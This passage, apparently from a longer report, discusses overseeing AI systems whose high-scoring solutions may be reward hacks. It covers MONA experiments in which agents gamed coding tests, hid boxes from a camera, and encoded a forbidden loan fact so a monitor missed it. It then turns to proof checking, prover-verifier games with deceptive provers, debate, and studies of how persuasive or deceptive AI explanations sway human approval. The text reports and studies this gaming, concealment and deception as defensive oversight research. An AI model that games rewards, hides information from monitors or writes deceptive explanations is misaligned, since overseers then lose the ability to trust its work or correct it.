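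After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking the reward. When a problem asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed every test and saved eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward because of a small penalty for length. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across the experiment, the MONA agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither saw in training, so a designer who looked only at the training scores would have chosen the worse programmer.

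Under MONA, an agent could still cheat in the second step by writing a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. This takes only one bad action, so the designers have to discourage it in some other way.

Camera Dropbox, a simulated world on a four-by-four grid, allowed longer plans. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so the hack always earns more if the agent has time to finish it.

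For approval, Farquhar and colleagues used the expected future reward of a policy that behaves as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data they released. With a neural-network agent, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always hacked. MONA stopped the hacking in about as many training steps as it took to teach the task from scratch, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

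Farquhar and colleagues also varied the agent's horizon, meaning how many steps ahead it optimised, and added random errors to the approval. A longer horizon made hacking more likely. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but the researchers could still find one that gave good performance without hacking. A designer who didn't know what the hack was would have to guess that horizon.

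In a third experiment, the model summarised simulated loan applications and then decided each one from its summary. The rules barred it from using one fact about the applicant. Ordinary training taught it to convey that fact in ways a monitor missed. Training with MONA did not, and changing the fact did not affect the MONA agent's performance.

The researchers also tested an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training therefore does not always find a multi-step hack, even a profitable one. The three successful experiments show that MONA can prevent hacks that researchers deliberately made available, but they can't show how common such hacks are elsewhere.

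### When outcomes get back into the approval

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the effect of breaking their own rule. In the loan task, they replaced the rater's approval with the reward from a trial run, in which a frozen model, which training could no longer change, read the agent's summary and made the decision. Reward hacking returned even though the agent still optimised only one step. It learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use the forbidden fact.

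The safest form of approval they describe depends on whether an action would help the overseer finish the task herself. This form is also very restrictive, because she has to know how to finish the task. They expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, because she can recognise a good plan more easily than she can produce one.

She might also ask a more capable predictor, such as a prediction market, but traders who noticed the forbidden fact in a loan summary could correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating. If the overseer instead finishes the task in a simulator and rewards the agent for the result, the agent can gain by nudging her towards a hack. And if the agent itself finishes the task in the real world and the approval reflects the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement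 learning again.

Most of the Camera Dropbox experiments used an ideal overseer, which real designers don't have. Heath replaced it with two simple models trained on examples. One predicted the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two chances. With the best version, the agent was never observed hacking, but it did what its designers intended in only 11.9% of cases and did neither in the rest.

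Heath treats this result cautiously, as it comes from a small pilot with mostly single runs. The best version was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The approval models also needed examples labelled as hacking, so somebody had to know what the hack looked like, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody does. It is therefore still unclear whether a learned overseer can make an agent both safe and useful.

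### What it would cost to give up Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues use Move 37 to argue for their restriction, although it seems to count against it. They point out that the reward in Go is exact. A strategy that wins under the rules has done what the designers wanted, however baffling it is. AlphaGo could still misjudge a position, as it did in the fourth game, but it could not win in a way that defeated the designers' aim.

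When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that has led to unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer measures what the designers want. Farquhar and colleagues argue that we can't rely on overseers to tell which it is, or even to realize that they need to ask.

Whether to allow such strategies then depends on the stakes. Suppose a fraction p of the baffling, high-scoring strategies are real discoveries, each worth G, and the others each cost L. Allowing them pays on average only if

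p · G > (1 − p) · L, or p > L / (G + L).

If a hidden failure does nine times as much harm as a discovery does good, more than 90% of the strategies must be real discoveries for accepting them to do more good than harm on average. A designer who can't tell discoveries from hidden failures will also find it hard to estimate that share.

The argument is weaker when the overseer has time to investigate. Hodjat and Feldt both worked out what had caused their suspicious results, but Hodjat's team could test every possible input and Feldt could inspect his simulator. An overseer may be able to do neither when an agent takes thousands of steps and has lasting effects on the world.

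Farquhar and colleagues concede that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, but say that MONA can still produce agents better than any human. They prove that if the approval for each action is the future reward an expert would expect to earn after taking it, the resulting agent earns at least as much as the expert. If approval were instead a perfect player's expected future reward, the agent would be perfect too, and could play Move 37 if it was the best move. The obstacle is the overseer's limited judgement, but overseers can approve moves they would never have thought of, as Fan and his colleagues did with AlphaGo's jump at move 40 of the fifth game.

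Move 37 may also be a poor measure of how much performance is lost when only prior approval counts. According to KataGo's main developer, AlphaGo had other moves of about equal value, so an overseer who vetoed this one would have lost little. But AlphaGo's strength came from its whole style of play, and the small losses from many vetoes could add up to a lost game. Nobody has trained a Go program with MONA to test this.

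Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring, rather than MONA, as the first step for the AI systems of 2025, because they thought developers could probably detect and correct those systems' reward hacks. They wanted to have MONA ready for systems whose hacks people can't detect or correct, and would consider using it earlier where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable. They warned that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the bad behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor misses.

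MONA also leaves designers free to look at results after training. Farquhar and colleagues did this when they used hidden tests to show that the MONA agent was the better programmer. Their restriction applies to what the agent learns from, so a designer can follow it and still reject a finished system that works badly. But if she trained hundreds of agents and kept the one with the best results, she would again be selecting for outcomes and might select a hack.

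### The disagreement over hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues, who asked simulated customers to rate a shopping assistant after learning how their purchases turned out. Farquhar and colleagues see the assistant's flattering answers as single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not address. They would keep outcomes out of the feedback and deal with flattery in other ways, such as scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people evaluate work they could not judge unaided. They believe this will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, and they cite their loan experiment, in which hacking returned, as a warning about feedback given in hindsight.

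Liang and colleagues do not discuss MONA among related work, but their results show its main weakness. They object to feedback based on predictions because an assistant can distort the predictions, and MONA's approval is also a prediction. If designers treated a shopping conversation as one step and used the customer's immediate rating as approval, MONA would be the same as the ordinary training that left customers worse off.

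However, that experiment compared an uninformed early judgment with a better-informed later one. An overseer who had the chatbot's table of product features would have caught the false claim about 8K resolution before anyone bought a television. The result therefore shows that customers are poor overseers when they lack the relevant facts, but it does not settle whether a well-informed person should judge before or after the purchase.

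The loan experiment doesn't settle the case against hindsight either. Its final reward was designed to favour decisions that used the forbidden fact, whereas the simulated shop checked whether customers got what they needed. But an assistant in that shop can still steer the customer's choice, much as the loan agent steered the frozen model. One assistant did so by lying about the cheaper dishwasher.

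The two methods therefore protect against different failures:

| Failure | MONA | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim that the outcome exposes | Prevents it only if the overseer spots it in advance | Discourages it |
| A false claim that the outcome never exposes | Prevents it only if the overseer spots it in advance | Does not reliably prevent it |
| An early step that makes a later evaluation easier to pass | Removes the incentive | Can reward it |
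| A good strategy that nobody understands beforehand | Probably never learns it | Can reward it if the outcome measures its value |

MONA has a further advantage when a system could gain by changing what people want. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, converting Bob to conspiracy theories benefits the system only because of the ratings he gives afterwards. Hindsight feedback from the converted Bob would reward the conversion, but a MONA agent optimises one step at a time, so it has no incentive to convert him for those later ratings. Heath suggests testing MONA on recommendation systems for this reason, but notes that someone would first have to define approval that reflects real value to the user instead of engagement.

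The evidence favours hindsight for a single purchase whose result is easy to check, at least compared with asking a customer who can't inspect the goods. The case for MONA is strongest in long tasks where early actions can affect how people measure the result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulations may not capture cause and effect in complex processes with many stages. But MONA depends on overseers predicting the consequences of individual steps, which may be just as hard in such processes.

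## The view that approval should count only after independent checking

Farquhar and colleagues want the overseer to judge before the outcome, while Liang and colleagues want her to judge after it. On another view, the timing matters much less than whether the approval is manufactured. Approval at either time is good evidence if a bad solution with an equally good explanation would not have won it.

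People who take this view want a check that doesn't rely on the system's account of its own work. Hodjat's team checked its evolved program by running it on every possible input, but few problems are small enough for that. Three other methods are available, and they get weaker the more they depend on persuasion. A machine-checked proof doesn't depend on it at all. Prover-verifier training relies on a small model trained against deception, and debate relies on a judge whom one of the two speakers may be trying to mislead.

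### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written as code. In Lean, one such program, a small component called the kernel has to confirm that every step follows by the rules of logic. It checks nothing else, so a false proof should fail even if it comes with a confident, elegant explanation.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, containing solutions to or partial progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

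The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the checking works, because there was only one error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 14 more that needed repairs, and consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would normally reject a proof with a wrong sign in it.

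The check is independent only if it is run by someone other than whoever produced the solution. Anthropic once asked the Xena post's writer to look at 13 million lines of Lean code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer would make no claim about the code before seeing it compile, which took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In August 2026 Lean's developers dealt with several that could have let a false proof through. An AI system trying to get a proof accepted might look for such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this concern theoretical because he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to.

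The developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that now come with Lean alongside the official kernel. One of them, con-leche, has been mathematically proved consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking procedure. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, so the two checkers are not fully independent. A fault in Lean's compiler could still corrupt con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate it into a second programming language, where the same fault is very unlikely to occur. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

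### A counterexample that came without a story

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps F that use polynomials to send each point to another. The Jacobian determinant of F describes how the map stretches space around a point. If it isn't zero there, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo F as a whole.

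In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's language model Fable. The title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* gives an idea of how little persuasion the announcement on X contained. In three variables, x, y and z, the map is

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

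F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can recover the starting point from the result. Anybody can confirm this with school arithmetic. For the second point, for example, F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the whole argument in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry is dated the day of the announcement.

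The mathematician Terence Tao found the result easy to check but hard to understand. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he writes that the map looks at first like "a massive miracle". A map of this degree could have a determinant with 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and all of them must be zero. Mathematicians have since explained the map in geometric terms. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, looked for a simpler explanation and could explain which terms appear in the map but not their coefficients.

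Reconstructions of the purpose of Move 37 probably helped people accept the move. In this case, nobody needed an explanation to accept the result, so no explanation could have misled them. But the case is unusually favourable, because the answer was hard to find and very easy to check. An engineer who receives a strange design for a detector or a robot seldom has a calculation that can show within minutes whether it works.

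### Training an explainer against a sceptic

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make ordinary written solutions easier to check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct.

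The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with a correct solution in its helpful role and a wrong one in its "sneaky" role. In each round of training, the researchers first trained a verifier on earlier solutions, half of them wrong, and then trained the prover against it.

The aim was a prover and verifier that satisfy two conditions. Let π(x) be the helpful prover's solution to problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, between 0 and 1. Then

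completeness: for every x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1;

soundness: for every x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness requires that a bad solution fail however convincing its explanation is. No trained verifier meets this requirement perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how much training a deceptive prover needed to fool the verifier. Verifiers from later rounds took longer to fool. After the initial round, no attack fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until round four.

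The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. With the helpful prover, people became more accurate and faster from round to round. By the end, they could check its solutions as well as the untrained model's, and many more of its solutions were correct. With the deceptive prover, people became less accurate from round to round as the mistakes became subtler, but this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

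The training therefore produced one model that explains correct answers more clearly and another that hides mistakes better. People benefited from the first, but only the researchers knew which model had written a given solution. A designer who reads an AI system's explanation of its own work doesn't know which kind of model wrote it. She would do better to use the trained verifier alongside her own judgement, at least on problems like those it was trained on.

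Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover also solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%. They divided the work between a solver, trained only to be correct, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's answer in a form the verifier can check. In their tests with smaller models, 57.0% of the solver's answers were correct, as were 56.9% of the translated solutions. A prover trained by a method similar to the older one answered 22.3% of problems correctly.

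Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their translator also almost always keeps the solver's answer, and about 43% of those answers were wrong in these tests. A clear explanation from such a system is therefore no sign that the answer is right, and judging whether it is depends entirely on the verifier. Both methods also need training problems with known answers, which a designer facing a completely new kind of solution does not have.

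### Giving the system an opponent

In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a less informed judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one model, which argues for the wrong answer half the time. A designer who listens to an AI system explain its own solution is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

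*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared debate with consultancy, using questions about a story that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations, which a program checked against the text. Model judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after a consultancy. With the stronger judges, accuracy after a debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge.

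The researchers then made the speakers more persuasive, for example by having each one draft several arguments and use the one most likely to win. This raised the judges' accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy, because consultants gained more persuasive power when arguing for the wrong answer than for the right one. A more persuasive system is therefore more dangerous to a designer who hears it alone, but it may help her if an equally persuasive opponent answers it.

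Results with human judges are mixed. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues in which debates between people did not make time-limited judges more accurate, and a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Even in the favourable experiment, the stronger model judges were wrong about a quarter of the time. Those judges also had quotations that a program had verified, and a designer needs something similar, such as test results or lines of code she can look up. An opponent also doesn't help if neither speaker notices the problem. Two models debating the Lausanne plasma controller could have argued at length about its stability without mentioning the strain on the coils.

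### One solution taken through the checks

A designer can use the sequence below, which combines these methods with ordinary precautions from experimental science. It is not a published standard.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to speed up a program that recalculates every customer's balance each night. The new version takes four minutes instead of three hours. The system explains that most accounts don't change from one day to the next, so the new version recalculates only those that have changed.

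The engineer wrote down her criteria before she asked for the program. The balances must match the old program's to the cent. Backdated corrections must show up the same night. The new program must not read the old one's output. Writing these down first makes her less likely to drop a requirement later because of a good explanation.

Before reading the explanation, she also writes down her first verdict. She is 80% sure she should reject the solution, because it probably skips accounts. Having this record helps keep hindsight bias from distorting her memory of the verdict.

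A colleague who has not read the explanation then runs both programs on 60 days of past data, runs them again on randomly altered copies of the accounts, and logs every file the new program opens. All the balances match except those of three customers, each of whom had a correction dated to an earlier month.

A second AI system is now assigned to argue that the program is an exploit. Each side may cite only code and test results that the engineer can inspect. The opponent points to a line of code that looks for changes by date and so misses any correction with an old date. The first system replies that such corrections are rare. This is true and might have persuaded her if there were no opponent, but same-night corrections were on her list. She rejects the program and asks for a repair. If the repaired version passes the same tests, she can approve it, even though her first verdict was to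 reject the program for a reason that was partly right.

The last step is a control that tests the reviewers. Suppose the company collects 20 sound programs and 20 known exploits, such as programs that copy old results. The same AI system writes an explanation for each, with instructions to make the best case it can, and the company gives them all the same length and polish. Reviewers who don't know which programs are exploits judge each one at first sight and again after reading its explanation. A separate group sees the independent test results instead of the explanations. The results might look like this:

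| Programs | Approved at first sight | Approved after the explanation | Approved after the test results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sound programs | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| 20 known exploits | 3 | 12 | 2 |

If the reviewers withdrew no approvals, the explanations turned rejection into approval for nine sound programs and nine exploits. Such a change would therefore not help the company tell the two kinds apart. If the company had looked only at the sound programs, it would have concluded that explanations correct hasty first verdicts. Bayes' rule can turn such approval rates into the probability that an approved program is sound. The test results separate sound programs from exploits much better, because they leave only two exploits that the reviewers could wrongly approve.

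A control with only 20 exploits gives a rough estimate, since two approvals are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The collection also contains only exploits that somebody has caught, and an unknown one may be harder to spot. Using a model trained to deceive, like the "sneaky" prover, would make the control harder to pass. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar use for theirs, producing subtle errors to train models that criticise other models' work.

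### Whether the checked solution is the one the designer wanted

The main objection to this view is that a proof or test shows that a solution works, not that it is what the designer wanted. The engineer's tests compare a program with her criteria, and a Lean proof establishes a statement written in code. If the criteria or the statement leaves out something important, a solution that exploits the gap will pass the check. For example, Lange and colleagues' softmax kernel gave the right output for every input but was pointless.

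The mathematics released in October has the same difficulty. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that in about 38 of 290 cases the Lean code did not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, so this was not deception, but a reader who saw only that the manuscript "came with Lean code" could still have concluded that a computer had checked the main result.

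Xena also gives an example of how a small slip can change a statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean allows the numbers to be zero, and then 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

That kind of mistake shows up when someone tries to prove the statement, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is too weak can go unnoticed because it can still be proved. If somebody added the condition that a equals b, the theorem would be true and far easier to prove, and the kernel would rightly accept the proof, but it would not be a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Requiring a proof is therefore better at catching statements that demand too much than statements that demand too little, and a system can exploit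 the second kind to succeed more easily.

The best reply is that checking leaves the designer with a smaller and safer judgement. One of the October manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove that no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, lie in a certain region. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. A mathematician can compare those nine lines with the problem without following the proof or listening to the system that wrote it. She could even write them herself before the system starts work, so that nothing the system writes can influence them.

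Machine checking saves less work when the statement being proved is itself long. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena blog, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the blog's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them all. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. Most engineering goals are even harder to write down than a theorem.

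People can also object to a correct result for reasons other than correctness. *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, August 2026) reported objections to earlier OpenAI results on grounds of academic standards. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. A proof checker could not have settled this dispute, because the objections were not only about whether the theorems were true.

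A designer can turn wishes like these into criteria for the next solution. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI before the October release, and published the manuscripts with procedures for revisions and citations. But a designer can write down only the wishes she knows she has, as the physicists in Lausanne found.

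## How a persuasive explanation can produce approval for a bad solution

A designer often has no proof or independent test of a solution, so she has only her own judgement and the AI system's account of its work. Her approval is weaker evidence that a solution is good if she would often approve bad ones too, and a persuasive explanation can make her approve more of them.

Take some invented figures. Half of the surprising solutions she sees are good, and without any explanation she approves 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Since good and bad solutions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

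P(good | approved) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose the system explains each solution so well that she approves 80% of the bad ones, while her approval of good ones stays at 95%:

P(good | approved) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

A solution had a 50% chance of being good before the designer looked at it, so her approval after hearing an explanation is very weak evidence that it is good. If only one solution in ten is good, the explanations lower the chance that an approved solution is good from about 35% to 12%.

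The imaginary company that mixed 20 sound programs with 20 known exploits had a milder form of this problem. Before the explanations, its reviewers approved nine sound programs and three exploits, so 75% of the approved programs were sound. Afterward, they approved 18 sound programs and 12 exploits, and the share fell to 60%. They made 26 correct decisions out of 40 both times, so the explanations had made them more willing to approve programs but no better at telling sound ones from exploits.

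### Longer explanations and higher confidence

People tend to trust an answer more when its explanation is longer, even if the extra words don't help them judge it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of 301 participants, recruited online, saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to judge the answers themselves, so they had to rely mainly on the explanations.

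The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations.

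A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some questions came with only a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Extra text raised people's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. They were least confident with the single sentence and most confident with long explanations. Their scores with long explanations (0.54) and with the single sentence (0.57) did not really differ.

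A designer often knows more about her field than these participants knew about theirs. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. They resemble a designer judging a solution outside her expertise, as Schoenauer's team was doing before the seismic expert saw its rock layouts.

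Steyvers and colleagues also looked for a remedy by simulating an assistant whose wording expresses uncertainty when its internal probability is low. To do this, they kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match that probability. People's estimates then separated right from wrong answers better than they had with ordinary explanations, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Honest wording about uncertainty can show a designer what to check more carefully, but she still needs a method for checking it.

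### The feeling of having understood

An explanation sometimes ends in an "aha" moment, when the parts of a strange solution suddenly seem to fit. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether this feeling can make a claim seem true even when the feeling is unrelated to whether the claim is true. They gave 300 people statements in which one word was scrambled. According to Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, each person saw 26 statements, half of them false, and had 20 seconds to unscramble each word. One false statement placed the Cocos Islands, an Australian territory, in "idnionsea" (Indonesia).

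People rated a statement as truer when they had solved an anagram in it, and truer still when the solution came with a feeling of insight. This happened with both true and false statements, even though unscrambling a word, such as the name of the country said to own an island, gives no evidence that the statement is true. The effect was 0.63 standard deviations when people reported an aha moment.

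Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated the experiment with claims that nobody can prove, such as that free will is an illusion. In a first sample of 1,500 people, claims that came with an aha moment averaged 7.21 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.35 for the others. In a second sample of the same size, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. The differences are modest, but an irrelevant word puzzle was enough to produce them. A real explanation is at least about the solution, so a reader has more excuse for treating an aha moment as evidence.

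In a further experiment, some participants solved the anagram, waited ten seconds, and only then saw the claim. Their average rating was 5.98, compared with 6.94 when the anagram and the claim appeared together, and almost the same as the 5.97 from people who rated the claim before solving anything. The experiment shows that the feeling has to coincide with the claim, as it does for a designer who suddenly understands an explanation while thinking about the solution. It did not test whether waiting before she decides would help her, because the participants who waited had not seen the claim while they were solving the anagram.

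Feelings of insight do carry some information. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task in 100 people. In one, participants looked for a word that forms a compound with each of three others, a puzzle with a single right answer. The strength of a participant's insight had an average correlation of 0.59 with being right. In the other, they thought of unusual uses for objects such as a brick, and the correlation between insight and independent judges' creativity ratings was only 0.16. On five-point scales, each extra point of insight went with a rise of 0.27 in participants' ratings of their own ideas, but only 0.08 in the judges' ratings.

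The same paper reanalyses the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. Six months later, the writers rated the ideas that had come with an aha moment lower than they had at first (4.59 out of 7, down from 5.07), while the physicists rated theirs higher (4.45, up from 3.98). McGuinness and colleagues consider physics problems more likely to have one right answer. The diaries are weaker evidence than the laboratory tasks because the people who had the ideas also rated them both times.

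These studies examined people's insights about their own ideas. If the pattern also holds for ideas that someone else explains, a designer can put some trust in a feeling of insight when she is checking whether a program returns the right number, but much less when she is deciding whether an odd design is worth building. Even when checking the program, she should not rely on the feeling too heavily. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports that experimenters can reliably induce aha moments for wrong solutions to anagrams, though these feel weaker than genuine ones.

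### Agreement with wrong recommendations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at earlier experiments that seemed to show that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. They noticed that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised. In two experiments on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 86% or 87% of the time, and people on their own were right 51% to 55%. People with the AI's help reached about 74%, so they would have done better by leaving the decision to the AI.

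Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree more often will look like an improvement. Suppose a share q of the recommendations are right, and explanations raise acceptance of the right ones by x and of the wrong ones by y. In a yes-or-no task, accuracy then changes by

q · x − (1 − q) · y.

An explanation that only persuades raises approval of right and wrong solutions by the same amount, say 10 percentage points. If the AI is right 87% of the time, the accuracy of people's decisions rises by 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points. If it is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change, and if it is right less often, accuracy falls. In an experiment with a very good AI, a rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the explanations inform people or merely persuade them.

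Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the law school questions. People helped by the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

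In a pilot with 150 people, the explanation did less harm when it also highlighted the words that counted against the recommendation. This gave readers some of the benefit of a debate, because they could see the evidence the other side would have used.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models (2025)* tested the fluent written explanations that language models now produce, which are less crude than highlighted words. Participants answered eight factual questions. For each one, they saw an answer from Theta, an invented assistant that was right half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer.

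When Theta was wrong and gave only its answer, participants answered correctly 21.8% of the time. Adding an explanation, which gave them reasons to agree with Theta, lowered this to 17.2%. Adding sources they could check instead raised it to 31.8%, which is still low.

The researchers' earlier interview study with 16 people gives some idea of why. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained an answer, the more they could rely on it. In seven of the 11 cases where a participant reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, they had checked sources. Contradictions, which a smoother explanation would not have contained, also prompted people to look further, for example when ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that both had hosted twice.

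### Arguments for false claims

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied explanations that deliberately argue for a false conclusion, whereas wrong recommendations are usually accidental. They asked 589 people to rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. Some saw only a label of true or false, while others also saw reasons from GPT-3, an early language model. For each news headline, the researchers had one explanation of why it was true and one of why it was false.

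A wrong label without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding wrong reasons increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, more than 40% in each case. Most of the total effect still came from the label.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance, and there is a less alarming explanation for at least part of the difference. People who already think a true headline is probably true can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation confirms it, but they can lower it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it. The result still matters to a designer whose first verdict was right, because a deceptive explanation can move her furthest in the wrong direction.

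Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against misleading explanations. However, people found explanations less credible when the reasons did not logically support the conclusion. Checking the logic is therefore worthwhile, but the designer also needs facts from outside the explanation to detect a false premise in a logically valid argument.

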